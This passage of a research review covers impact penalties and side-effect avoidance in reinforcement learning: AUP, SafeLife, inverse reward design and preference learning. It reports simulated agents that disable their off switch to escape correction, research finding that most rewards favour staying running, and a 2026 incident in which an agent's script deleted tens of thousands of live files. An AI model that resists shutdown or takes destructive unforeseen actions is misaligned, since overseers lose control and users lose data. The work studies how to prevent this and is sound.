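Suppose there are three other goals. If the robot does nothing, its Q-value is 5 for putting flowers in the vase, 4 for standing by the window and 3 for collecting broken china. If it breaks the vase, the Q-values become 0, 4 and 4. The changes are 5, 0 and 1, which add up to 6, while the Q-values for doing nothing add up to 12. The robot loses 6/12 of λ, or 0.5λ.

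The goals can even be random ones, and Turner and colleagues gave each state a random reward between 0 and 1. They reason that designers make mistakes and correct them later. A factory robot with the wrong reward might break an expensive machine, and correcting the reward wouldn't repair it. But the machine is useful for many purposes, so breaking it would also lower the robot's Q-values for many random goals. By protecting its ability to pursue those goals, the robot may also protect its ability to pursue the right one, even if that isn't in the set. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests that preserving this ability may be easier than teaching the agent the right goal.

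Turner (2022) later expressed the idea as a two-player game in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*. The human knows the goal but tells the agent only after some time. Until then, the agent does best by maximising its expected performance over all the goals the human might plausibly have.

### Should gains in ability count?

Because of its vertical bars, the AUP formula penalises gains as well as losses. In the example, the robot is penalised for becoming better at collecting broken china. This seems odd, since becoming more able to do what people want does no harm.

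Turner and colleagues justify penalising gains in ability as well as losses with the case of an agent whose designers are about to switch it off. If the agent does nothing, it will soon be unable to achieve any goal. If it hides or disables the switch, it keeps all its abilities. Compared with doing nothing, this is an enormous gain and no loss, so an agent penalised only for losses could escape correction without penalty. Counting gains makes the penalty for escaping large. It also gives the agent no reason to switch itself off when nobody else is about to, because that would be an enormous loss.

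The size of the penalty depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose one of the other goals gives 1 point for every step in which the agent is on, and the agent has two steps in which to disable the off-switch. With γ at 0.996, disabling it now gives a Q-value of 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Waiting gives 249, because an agent pursuing that goal could still disable the switch on the next step, so the difference is only 1. If the agent uses rollouts to compare disabling the switch with doing nothing until the designers turn it off, the difference is about 250.

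In small simulations, Krakovna and colleagues found problems both with penalising only losses and with penalising any difference. When the baseline was inaction from the start, agents penalised only for losses disabled the off switch, while those penalised for any difference left it alone. But the researchers warn that penalising gains also discourages good changes. Saving the vase on the conveyor belt preserves options that would otherwise disappear, so an agent penalised for that gain at every step again has a reason to put the vase back.

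More recent work does not always make the same choice as Turner and colleagues. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, used random goals and the stepwise baseline but counted only losses, because they wanted to penalise only harmful changes. Their grid worlds are based on the Chinese story of Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a water vat to save a child who had fallen in. The agent earns reward only for reaching a goal square quickly, and it may pass vats with or without someone inside.

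With the penalty alone, the agent rescued the trapped person in at most 0.3 per cent of attempts. Tong and colleagues then added a bonus for actions that improve the other person's prospects, which the agent estimated by applying its own Q-values to the person's position. The rescue rate rose above 99 per cent. But these worlds have no off switch, so they don't test the danger that led Turner and colleagues to count gains in the penalty.

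That danger may be general. In the 2022 thesis, Turner proves that in many MDPs, most reward functions favour policies that keep the agent running and its options open. A designer who penalises only losses therefore needs another way to ensure that people can switch the agent off. Penalising gains as well makes an agent less useful when its job is to improve things.

### Rewarding the ability to do the next task

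Krakovna and colleagues tried to derive the penalty from the simpler idea that a broken vase matters because someone may later want the agent to do something with the vase. They therefore give the agent a bonus for being able to complete a future task that it doesn't yet know. Each possible task is to reach a particular state, and all tasks are equally likely. If the agent needs n steps to complete a task from its current state, the bonus for that task is proportional to γⁿ.

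This alone would bring back interference. Some future tasks involve the sushi, so the agent would take it from the hungry person to keep those tasks possible. To prevent this, the agent imagines a second agent that did nothing during the present task and then also attempts the future one. It gets the bonus only once both have reached the goal. If the second agent needs n′ steps, and nothing in the world is random, the bonus is proportional to

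γ^max(n, n′)

In the second agent's world, the person has already eaten the sushi. A task that requires the sushi is impossible there, so the first agent gets no bonus for that task whatever it does. The second agent can still put flowers in the vase, so for that task the first agent gets a bonus if the vase is intact and none if it has broken the vase beyond repair.

The formula also allows a short proof that the bonus gives the agent no incentive to interfere. Krakovna and colleagues say that a bonus creates such an incentive if an agent with no task could earn more of it by acting than by following the baseline policy, such as doing nothing. Since max(n, n′) is never smaller than n′, the bonus for any task is never larger than γ^n′, and an agent that does nothing already gets that much. The proof covers only worlds without chance. In such worlds, the bonus also creates the same incentives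 as relative reachability. For instance, if the first agent needs five steps and the second needs three, the bonus falls short of its maximum by γ³ − γ⁵, which is the loss that relative reachability would count.

### Skills with few side effects

An agent can also learn to limit its impact before anyone gives it a task. *Focused Skill Discovery* (Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen, 2025) describes the world by a set of variables, such as the agent's position, the tools it has collected and the condition of each plant. The agent practises skills that each change a chosen variable. It earns reward for controlling that variable and loses reward for changing the others. When it later gets a task, it can combine these skills with its basic actions.

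An earlier method with a similar aim rewarded skills for all having the same effect on the other variables. Colaço Carr and colleagues point out that skills can meet this condition and still have side effects. If every movement of a robot arm knocked over a cup of coffee, the movements would all have the same effect on the cup, so the method would not penalise them.

In one of their grid worlds, the agent can't collect the treasure without getting muddy, and it then leaves mud on clean squares until it washes in a puddle. The researchers wanted fewer than five muddy squares, but they rewarded the agent only for collecting the treasure, washing and reaching a corner. Agents with focused skills still stayed within the limit, whereas agents with other kinds of skill did not. In a separate test where the reward did include the limit, focused skills failed if the agent had learned them with the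 penalty set to zero.

The method uses a starting-state baseline, comparing the world at the end of a skill with the world at the beginning. In these grid worlds, nothing changes unless the agent acts. But on the conveyor belt, the sushi moves even if the agent does nothing, so a focused skill might well interfere with it.

Colaço Carr and colleagues had to include the number of muddy squares among the agent's variables, but they did not have to tell it that mud was bad. Without that variable, the agent would not have been penalised for the mud it spread.

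## How well do impact penalties work, and what do they miss?

Researchers first tried impact penalties in gridworlds, simulated rooms with a few dozen states, like the one with the conveyor belt. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) describes two typical ones. One is the puzzle with the box that can get stuck in a corner. In the other, a person paces back and forth across the agent's path, and the agent should not bump into them. The agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal.

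*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) reports that AUP avoided side effects in such worlds using only randomly generated goals, though it needed about five of them for the box puzzle. But each of these worlds contains a single side effect that a researcher put there on purpose, so success in them is weak evidence of how AUP would do in messier surroundings.

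### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test, set on a grid of cells that follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell dies unless it has two or three. These rules can produce patterns that stay still, repeat, travel across the grid or grow chaotically.

The agent walks around the grid and can add or remove living cells next to it. It earns three points for each cell it adds to a marked area, or one point for each unwanted red cell it removes. The grid also contains green patterns, which don't affect the reward. Many are fragile. The agent can disturb a changing pattern just by walking up to it, because cells next to the agent stop changing.

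To score side effects, the benchmark simulates the same level without the agent and compares the green cells in the two versions. Some levels involve chance, so Wainwright and Eckersley average each version over 1,000 successive states. The score is the lowest total number of points needed to rearrange one set of green cells into the other. Moving a cell one square adds about 0.2 points, moving it five squares adds about 0.76, and adding or removing a cell adds 1. A perfectly safe agent scores zero, and disturbing one green pattern typically adds about 4. Researchers should use this score only for testing, since an agent trained on it would just learn to avoid green cells.

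SafeLife levels have billions of possible states and many opportunities for side effects, some of which develop long after the agent has moved on. Some levels contain "spawners", which create yellow cells at random, so the agent hardly ever sees the same state twice. Having so many states is a serious problem for relative reachability, which compares every state with every other. A world with 50 states has 2,500 such pairs, and one with a billion states has a billion billion.

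Wainwright and Eckersley first trained agents without a penalty. Side effects fell by 30 to 50 per cent early on, as the agents learned to focus on their task. Further training made the agents more efficient but no safer. The researchers then penalised agents for every cell that differed from its starting state. This made the agents somewhat safer on still levels, but when the penalty was weighted heavily, they never finished their tasks. On levels with spawners, the penalty gave agents an incentive to destroy the spawners before new cells could appear.

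### AUP on four SafeLife tasks

The 2020 experiments by Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli are still the main test of AUP in a complex environment. The agent could not learn a random reward for each of billions of states, so the researchers derived a goal from its observations. The agent first acted at random for 100,000 steps, and the researchers used what it saw to train an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input. The autoencoder reduced each view of the grid to a single number, which served as the reward for one other goal. The agent spent a million steps learning Q-values for this goal, then 3.9 million learning its real task with the AUP penalty. The table compares this agent with one that trained for the same total number of steps without a penalty.

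| Task | Reward compared with the plain agent | Side effects compared with the plain agent |
|---|---|---|
| Add cells, with few green cells nearby | Higher | 28% |
| Add cells, with more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Add cells, with random spawners | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

AUP's result with spawners is the most impressive, because the simpler penalty for any change from the starting state failed there. An agent trained with that penalty wandered about and usually earned no reward. On two of the still tasks, however, the simpler penalty prevented more side effects than AUP and reduced the reward more.

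AUP is less restrictive because it penalises reversible changes only lightly. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in either direction within k steps, the values of those states differ by at most (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ) for any goal with rewards between 0 and 1. In SafeLife, γ was 0.97, so a change that the agent could undo in five steps could alter a value by at most 4.7, compared with a limit of about 33 for irreversible changes. The agent could therefore push crates around and put them back later with little penalty.

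Wainwright and Eckersley suggested that avoiding side effects would necessarily reduce performance. That may be true of optimal policies, but Turner and colleagues found that AUP sometimes made learning faster. They suspect the penalty happened to guide the agent towards useful behaviour in these tasks, in which case designers couldn't count on it to speed up learning in others.

The size of the improvement is also uncertain. When the researchers repeated the easiest task with different sets of levels and the same settings, AUP's side effects were just over half of the plain agent's, rather than 28 per cent. The researchers tested the agents on the same levels used for training, usually only eight. AUP's side effects tended to increase with the number of levels, though they stayed below the plain agent's. Raising the penalty's final weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and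 at higher weights it stopped moving.

The networks were small and took about eight hours to train on one graphics processor, so the results are weak evidence about the agents of 2026. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, applied a similar penalty to a language-model agent in a text game and cut its ethical violations by about 40 per cent without reducing its reward. They used scores from weaker language models instead of Q-values. They note that their method controls the long-run rate of violations and is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

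### Effects outside the agent's world-model

Even an impact penalty that worked perfectly in SafeLife could make up for a harm missing from the reward only if the agent predicted that harm. To choose an action, the agent has to estimate the action's penalty beforehand by comparing what it expects to happen if it acts with what it expects if it doesn't. An effect it doesn't expect doesn't change this estimate, however heavily the penalty is weighted.

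In the vase example, the penalty for breaking the vase under the stepwise baseline was 0.5β points, so the robot took the detour if β was above 4. That assumed its world-model predicted the breakage with certainty. If the model gives the breakage a probability of p, the expected penalty is 0.5βp, and the robot takes the detour only if βp is above 4. With p at 1 per cent, β would have to be above 400, and with p at zero, no β would be large enough. With β at 400, even a trivial change with a distance of 0.05 would carry a penalty of 20 points, twice the reward for the delivery, so the robot would probably do nothing.

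If training measures the penalty from the actual outcome, the penalty can include effects the agent didn't expect. The Q-values in AUP are also learned from experience, so even a model-free agent can learn that certain actions reduce its abilities. But the harm then has to occur during training and change something the agent can observe.

In the deletion of September 2026, an impact penalty based on the agent's expectations would have given it no reason to prefer a safer script, although nothing in the reports suggests that it had any impact penalty. The agent apparently expected its script to delete 7,332 files from the old mirror, which it was about to rebuild. The penalty for that would have been small, and rightly so, because the task required the change and the agent could soon reverse it. A safer script that removed the 614 junctions without following them would have had the same expected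 result and therefore the same penalty.

If the agent had expected to lose 48,218 live files, an impact penalty would have been very large even if nobody had told it to protect them. Impact penalties can therefore help in the upper right cell of the earlier table, where the agent predicts a harm that the designer left out. They don't help in the lower row, which includes this incident, because there the agent doesn't predict the harm.

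*An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) describes a related problem in automated planning, where a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads to a stated goal. People used to write the goal and the model of the world together, so the goal usually mentioned everything in the model that mattered. When a program learns the model from data, the person who sets the goal may not know what the model contains. The model may have no way to represent a side effect, or it may wrongly treat one as impossible. A person who explicitly forbids a side effect that the model treats as impossible can still get a plan that causes it, because the model wrongly predicts that the plan won't. This is close to what happened with the instruction to leave the original files alone.

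Klassen and colleagues also see an advantage in large, general-purpose learned models, which may represent far more than the task requires and could help the planner detect side effects that its user never thought of. In one of their examples, a robot truck leaks oil on its way to a factory, and the oil blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. The truck's goal involves only the factory, but the model includes the oil and its effects, so a planner that takes the animals' goals into account has the truck clean up a few squares. The researchers had written the oil into that model by hand, and without it the planner could not have detected the problem. They recommend that learned models cover more of an action's effects than the task requires.

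They also suggest that a system should track side effects while it carries out a plan. This could have limited the damage in September even though the agent had not foreseen it. Suppose a monitor had stopped the script once it had deleted more than the expected 7,332 files. If the script worked at a steady rate, that would have happened after about 14 seconds. Even if every file deleted by then had been live, over 40,000 other live files would have survived.

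### Can lost options reveal unforeseen damage?

The best reply to this objection is that the agent may not need to predict the particular harm. Turner and colleagues were surprised that AUP worked with only one random goal. They suggest that destroying a pattern reduces the agent's ability to achieve many goals, so measuring its ability to achieve almost any one of them will reveal the loss. If this is generally true, an action that causes unforeseen damage may often reduce some ability the agent tracks.

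An impact penalty can protect against some harms that neither the designer nor the agent foresaw. For example, an agent that thinks a hospital's power cable powers nothing will not predict that cutting it would harm patients. But the agent may well predict that it could no longer use the cable for anything, and an impact penalty could deter it from cutting the cable for that reason alone.

This reply is plausible for visibly destructive actions. It works less well when the agent thinks an action is harmless or easy to reverse, as it seems to have thought about the script. The damage and the lost options then both come from the deletion of the live files. An agent that doesn't expect the deletion won't expect either of them, so the correlation helps only if the agent foresees part of the damage.

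SafeLife doesn't test the reply directly. The green cells were missing from the reward, but the agent could see them, and the autoencoder learned from views that included them. The experiments therefore show that AUP can help with a harm the reward leaves out, but they don't test harms the agent can't observe. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may have distant effects that its Q-values don't reflect. The correlation may also be less reliable than it appears, because AUP did worse with four or eight goals than with one, and the researchers could not explain why.

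### Harmless changes and chaotic worlds

Impact penalties also have trouble with effects that the agent predicts. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose two reactions produce the same amount of the chemical, but one releases two tonnes of toxic waste per day and the other releases five tonnes of oxygen. The AI will choose the toxic reaction at any penalty weight low enough for it to run the plant at all. Such a penalty would also discourage a beneficial side effect, such as removing carbon dioxide from the air at no extra cost.

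AUP offers a partial answer, because the designer can choose goals that reflect what people value. With a goal that requires clean water, for instance, AUP would penalize the toxic waste more than the oxygen. But the designer then has to know which changes matter, which an impact penalty was supposed to make unnecessary. The alternative is to learn from people which changes matter to them.

Chaotic environments cause a different problem. Small disturbances grow quickly, so almost anything the agent does will eventually make the world very different from the baseline. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that changes the weather slightly by moving around. Most such changes don't matter, but a hurricane would. A high penalty weight deters the agent from moving even when the effect would be harmless, while a low one may not deter it from causing a hurricane.

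Impact penalties that compare two particular futures work less well as an agent's predictions improve. An agent that can't forecast the weather isn't penalised for changing it, whereas one with an excellent physics simulator would find that every step it takes has enormous effects. A better world-model is the obvious remedy for an agent's ignorance, but Lindner and colleagues conclude that an agent with one also needs a more intelligent way to measure impact. They recommend Armstrong and Levinstein's idea of comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead. An agent that is as likely to prevent a storm as to cause one would then get little or no penalty for moving. In 2021 they knew of no impact penalty that worked this way.

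The weight is hard to set even in calmer surroundings, as the motionless SafeLife agents show. Turner and colleagues raised it gradually during training, because an agent that faces the full penalty too early tends to give up before it has learned the task. Overman and Bayati instead adjust the weight during use:

new weight = old weight + η × (observed harm − target rate)

where η sets the size of each adjustment. With η at 0.1 and a target of 0.05, a harmful action with a loss of 1 raises the weight by 0.095, and each harmless one lowers it by 0.005. After one harmful action, the weight takes 19 harmless ones to return to where it was. This avoids guessing the right weight in advance, but somebody has to recognise the harm when it occurs, and the agent becomes more cautious only afterwards.

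An agent can also do damage during training. In the SafeLife experiments, the agent acted without any penalty for the first 1.1 million steps, and Turner and colleagues warn that AUP does not prevent serious mistakes while the agent is learning. Training in a simulator avoids real damage, but the agent can then learn only from side effects that the simulator can produce.

### Changes to what people believe

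Some side effects change what people know while leaving every object intact. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) defines an epistemic side effect as a change to someone's knowledge or beliefs that was not part of the agent's objective. A robot that moves your keys while you are out leaves you with a false belief about where they are. A robot that clears a table by throwing things over its shoulder may lose track of them. Even a true belief can be harmful, as when a virtual assistant tells someone that a shopping centre is open but not that it is unsafe to go there.

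Most impact penalties would miss these effects. A robot that puts the plates in the wrong cupboard can easily move them back, so its own abilities hardly change. The person's abilities change more, because they don't know where to look.

Klassen and colleagues therefore give the robot a bonus at the end of its task, proportional to the reward a person could then expect from their own task. They write this expected reward as V(h, s), where s is the actual state and h is everything the person has observed. The plates' location is part of s, but the person decides where to look for them based on h.

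The test used a small simulated kitchen, where a robot cooks a meal before a person comes in. The person can't see what the robot did or look inside closed cupboards. The person loses one point for each action they take, and extra points for an injury or illness. The table shows how many additional points the person lost because of what the robot had done. Of the other two robots, one had no bonus, and the other had a bonus calculated as if the person could see everything.

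| Situation | No bonus | Bonus assumes the person sees everything | Bonus allows for what the person can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person needs the dishes | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| The person needs the utensils | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The person needs the dishes but checks only one cupboard | Never finds them | 0 | 0 |
| A sign warns of a wet floor | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A cupboard contains expired food | 8 | 8 | 0 |

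In the first three situations, the robot without a bonus put everything in the nearest cupboard. The robot that assumed the person could see everything chose the cupboard the person could reach most quickly. Only the third robot put each item back where the person expected it, which lowered its score by four points. It also took a longer path around the warning sign, which the others knocked over, and closed the cupboard door so that the person would not find and eat the expired food.

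The results show that the method can work when the robot has accurate information about people. The researchers wrote the person's possible policies by hand, and the robot could see the whole kitchen. The robot avoids creating false beliefs in the person only when they would lower the person's reward, so it isn't penalized for a harmless deception. The September incident may also have had an epistemic side effect, since someone who checked only Git's surviving list of file names could have concluded that the files were safe.

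### Learning which actions can be undone

Relative reachability needs too many comparisons for a large world, and AUP needs extra training for its other goals. A cheaper approach is to learn directly which changes are hard to reverse. Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, train a neural network to give each state s a number, h(s), that tends to increase over time. Vases break more often than they mend themselves, so states with more broken vases tend to come later and get higher numbers. If a change is as likely to happen in one direction as the other, the number stays about the same. The agent's reward at each step becomes

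r − β × max(h(new state) − h(old state), 0)

The agent therefore loses reward for changes that are hard to reverse, without having to simulate a world in which it did nothing. The penalty can also grow in proportion to the damage. Rahaman and colleagues found that breaking a hundred vases increased h about a hundred times as much as breaking one, whereas under relative reachability the tenth broken vase added only about 0.001 to the penalty.

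What the network learns depends on whose behaviour it observes. If it watched someone who practises kintsugi, the Japanese art of repairing broken pottery, it might learn that broken vases usually become whole. The agent would then be penalised for mending vases rather than breaking them. To avoid this, Rahaman and colleagues collect data from an agent that acts at random and so is very unlikely to repair anything. But they acknowledge that such an agent explores complex environments poorly. It would soon knock over a vase, but almost never write a working script that follows a junction into someone's files. The learned numbers would therefore be least reliable for the inventive actions that are most likely to have unforeseen effects.

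*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises some later methods that also learn reversibility from the order of events for looking only a fixed number of steps ahead, applying one threshold to every situation and being unable to undo damaging actions. The paper's alternative updates its estimate of reversibility as the agent acts, and adds a rollback operation that returns the agent to an earlier state after a bad move. Rollback doesn't require the agent to predict harm, so it could help even when neither the designer nor the agent foresaw the damage, as long as something detects it in time.

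It also requires an earlier state to return to. A simulator can save one at every step, but on a real computer the saved copy has to be kept where the agent's actions can't change it. An agent in September might reasonably have judged that deleting a file was reversible because Git kept its history, but the script damaged that history too.

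## How can an agent learn which side effects people mind?

An agent with an impact penalty can't distinguish a scratched floor from a ruined heirloom unless it has information about which people mind more. People rarely list everything they mind, but they reveal much of it through the rewards they write for particular tasks, the condition they keep their homes in, their objections when something goes wrong, and the plans of their own that an agent could spoil. Researchers have built methods that learn from each of these.

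### The written reward as evidence

A designer usually writes a reward with certain situations in mind and checks that it works there. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, argue that an agent should treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and should interpret it in the light of those situations. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that work well in training:

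P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the value, under the true reward, of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The agent uses Bayes' rule to infer the likely true rewards from the written one.

Suppose a designer trains a delivery robot in a yard with two routes, one with six steps on dirt and the other with four steps, two of them on grass. Each step costs 1 point, and the designer adds a penalty of 2 points per grass square, so the robot keeps to the dirt. If the designer minds grass that much, the penalty improves the result from −8 to −6. If they don't mind grass, it worsens the result from −4 to −6. With β at 1, a designer who minds grass would write the penalty 88 per cent of the time, and one who doesn't would write it 12 per cent of the time. After seeing the penalty, a robot that started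 with even odds would assign an 88 per cent probability to the designer minding grass.

The robot then works in a yard that contains lava, the paper's deliberately dramatic example of a terrain absent from training. The written reward has no penalty for lava, but one would have made no difference in the training yard. A designer who dreaded lava was as likely to omit the penalty as one who didn't care, so the robot can't infer from the omission whether the designer minds lava.

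The robot also has to act cautiously on this uncertainty. Suppose it thinks a lava square is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10 points. Crossing one lava square takes four steps and going round takes six, and each step loses one point. The lava is worth zero on average, so a robot that maximises average reward crosses it, for −4 instead of −6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot choose the route with the best worst case. The worst case is −14 for crossing and −6 for the detour, so the robot goes round.

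In grid-world experiments on inverse reward design, lava covered 5 per cent of the test maps and none of the training maps. Robots using the method entered lava much less often than robots that took the written reward literally. This held even when the robot had no lava sensor and saw each square only as a list of 50 numbers. Both kinds of robot did worse when the designer first trained a classifier to label every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target.

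A drawback of the method is that the robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava. The method also needs a set of candidate rewards that includes something close to the true one. It can also go wrong when the designer overlooks a harm that was present in training. If the training yard had contained a vase and the robot had broken it without the designer noticing, the missing penalty would count as evidence that the designer didn't mind.

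### What an intact vase suggests

A careless step can break a vase, so an intact vase in a busy room suggests that someone has been walking round it. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into an algorithm in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. The algorithm tests many possible rewards for a person, Alice, who was in the room before the robot. For each reward, it calculates how Alice would probably have behaved over a certain number of time steps, and how likely that behaviour was to leave the room as the robot finds it. It then adds the reward that best explains the room to the one the designer wrote.

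Suppose someone who doesn't care about the vase would break it on 10 per cent of walks through the room, and someone who cares would break it on 1 per cent. If the vase has survived one walk by Alice, a robot that started with even odds should be 52 per cent sure that she cares. If it has survived 20 walks, the robot should be 87 per cent sure. If Alice never went near the vase, its survival is no evidence of whether she cares.

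Shah and colleagues compared their method with three others in five small worlds, one of which has two versions.

| World | Written reward alone | Penalty for any change from the start | Relative reachability | Inference from the initial state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the robot's route | Fails | Works | Works | Works |
| Moving toy train that breaks if stepped on | Fails | Fails | Works | Works |
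| Apples to pick, with no written reward | Fails | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Train needs a battery, and the reward mentions it | Works | Works if the penalty is small | Works if the penalty is small | Works |
| Train needs a battery, and the reward omits it | Fails | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Vase that Alice would never have passed | Fails | Works | Works | Fails |

The battery worlds show the main advantage of inferring preferences over penalizing impact. One of the two batteries is gone and the train is still running, so the robot infers that Alice wants the train to run and that she doesn't mind using up batteries. It then puts in the second battery, which both impact penalties discourage.

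In the last world, the robot was given Alice's starting point, and no sensible route from there passed the vase, so it learned nothing about vases and broke this one. When the researchers withheld her starting point, the robot had to consider routes that passed the vase, and it went around it.

The researchers gave the robot an accurate model of the room and a list of the features that might matter. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, a 2021 follow-up, presents an algorithm that learns the features instead and simulates backwards from the observed state. According to the paper, though, this state can't completely replace other information about the reward. Shah and colleagues also point out that people value some things they did nothing to preserve. The atmosphere contains oxygen despite human activity, so their algorithm would not infer that anyone wants it there.

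### Feedback within an agreed slack

People can also tell the agent what they mind after they have seen it work. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) point out in their survey, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, that an agent may see that it has scratched a wall without knowing that anyone objects. They also describe a self-driving car that drives fast through puddles and soaks pedestrians, because its model covers travel time and safety but not splashing.

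In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) keep the original task reward and learn a separate penalty from feedback. The user sets a slack, which limits how much expected task reward the agent may give up to reduce side effects. Within that limit, the agent does as little damage as it can. A constrained MDP instead limits the harm and maximises the reward. With slack, nobody has to decide how many minutes of delay are worth accepting to keep each unit of dirt off a rug.

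Once the agent knows which actions do harm, it can calculate the smallest slack that avoids them all. This is the difference in reward between the best plan with every action allowed and the best plan without the harmful ones. In the earlier vase example, the straight route earned 6 points and the detour 4, so the robot needs a slack of at least 2 to avoid breaking the vase. If the vase blocks the only route, no slack is large enough. The agent will also use all its slack on a tiny improvement if that is the only one available.

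The researchers compared several kinds of feedback in two simulated tasks, pushing a box across a room with rugs and driving through streets with puddles.

| Feedback | What the person does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact penalties | Gives a figure for randomly chosen actions | People seldom know the right figure |
| Approval | Accepts or rejects randomly chosen actions | An action is hard to judge in isolation |
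| Corrections | Watches the agent and names a better action | Someone has to watch all the time |
| Demonstrations | Performs the whole task | The agent learns nothing about places the person didn't go |

Corrections taught the agent most from the fewest examples. Exact penalties greatly reduced the damage after 500 answers, as did strict approval, which rejected even mild side effects. Demonstrations were better than no feedback, but more of them didn't always help. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, published in 2024, presents a method for the robot to choose both the kind of feedback and the situations to ask about, based on an estimate of how much it will learn.

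An agent can't use feedback to learn a distinction it can't observe. When the researchers hid the floor surface from the box-pushing robot, it received penalties for some pushes but not for others that looked identical, and it learned less well. They propose that the person instead change the surroundings, for instance by removing the rug. The robot then needs no new knowledge, but the person has to understand what the robot is likely to do.

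### Which question should the agent ask?

An agent can ask people which side effects they mind before it acts. If it waits for them to object, it has usually done some damage already. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes an agent that sorts the features of its surroundings into those it may change, those it must not change and those it is unsure about. It leaves the uncertain ones alone until someone tells it that it may change them.

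To avoid asking the user too much, the agent drops any question whose answer could never affect its plan. From the rest, it picks the question with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is how much worse the agent does than if it had asked something else. Suppose the only route it knows to be allowed takes ten minutes. Crossing a carpet would take four and opening a door would take seven, but the agent may ask about only one of them. It asks about the carpet, because that wastes at most three minutes, if the carpet is forbidden and the door would have been fine, whereas asking about the door could waste six, if the door is forbidden and the carpet would have been fine.

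In 1,500 simulated rooms with ten carpets each, this method had its greatest advantage when many carpets could affect the route and the agent could ask about only a few. A later paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, deals with agents that don't know of any permitted route. They ask as few questions as possible, on average, to find one or prove that none exists.

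The agent needs a complete model of its surroundings and a ready-made list of features. Zhang and colleagues mention a cat that gets out when a door is left open, and a user who wrongly assumes that the agent understands cats. If the agent's list includes doors but not the cat, the agent can only ask whether it may open the door, and the user might well say yes without thinking of the cat.

### Concern for whoever comes next

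Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, judge side effects by what they do to others. When the agent finishes its task, it receives a bonus based on the reward that others can expect from then on. Leaving out discounting, its final reward is

r + α Σ P(V) V(s′)

where r is its own reward, s′ is the state it leaves behind, and each V is a possible value function for someone who will act afterwards. The "caring coefficient" α sets how much their prospects count. An earlier experiment in which a robot put dishes where a person would look for them used a similar bonus.

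The researchers also tested a version in which two agents work at the same time. Both need the only key to a factory, and the first can leave without returning it.

| Caring coefficient | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
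| Above 1 | Lets the second agent go first | −33 | −25 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so returning it is worthwhile for any α above 1/90, or about 0.011. A very small amount of concern therefore prevents most of the harm. The first agent loses 8 points by waiting and saves the second 8, so more concern only moves the loss from one agent to the other.

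Unlike an impact penalty, the bonus can also reward the agent for helping others. In another example, the agent puts so much weight on a neighbour's garden that it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which stops a third agent from walking through the garden. The designer can make the bonus count only losses, or have it protect whoever would be worst off.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues do not say how an agent would obtain realistic value functions for the people around it. They also acknowledge that different people's rewards may be on different scales. If one neighbour's garden is worth 20 points and another's is worth 2,000, the agent will favour the second neighbour, even if both care equally about their gardens. And because the bonus comes at the end of the task, an agent that expects a bad bonus may have a reason never to finish.

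### Harms that people can't recognise

These methods work best when someone would recognise the harm at once, even if the designer never thought of it. The 2020 survey describes a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor. The designers had missed this problem, which emerged only after the product reached Asia, but any owner could see what was wrong without an expert's help.

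Such feedback is much less useful when side effects are delayed. If a cleaning fluid slowly rots a wooden floor, the owner may approve of every wipe for months. The 2022 feedback method covers only side effects that appear immediately after an action, and a designer who checks a robot's behaviour in training will also miss damage that appears later.

An automatic check can sometimes shorten the delay. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied language-model agents that did each other favours in shared software. Some of these favours harmed teams that weren't present. Without feedback, 43.9 per cent of favours were harmful. With a check for errors elsewhere in the software, this fell to 25.5 per cent when the check listed the files the agents had just edited, and to 20.7 per cent when it identified the code responsible. With these checks, the agents still granted most favours, whereas a penalty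 for harmful ones made them less cooperative. But such a check reports only the kinds of failure somebody has written a test for.

Other harms, such as a scratch behind a cupboard or a false belief the agent created, are hidden from the people who give feedback. People may also disagree about harms they can all see. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most major papers on training language models from human feedback don't report how often raters agreed.

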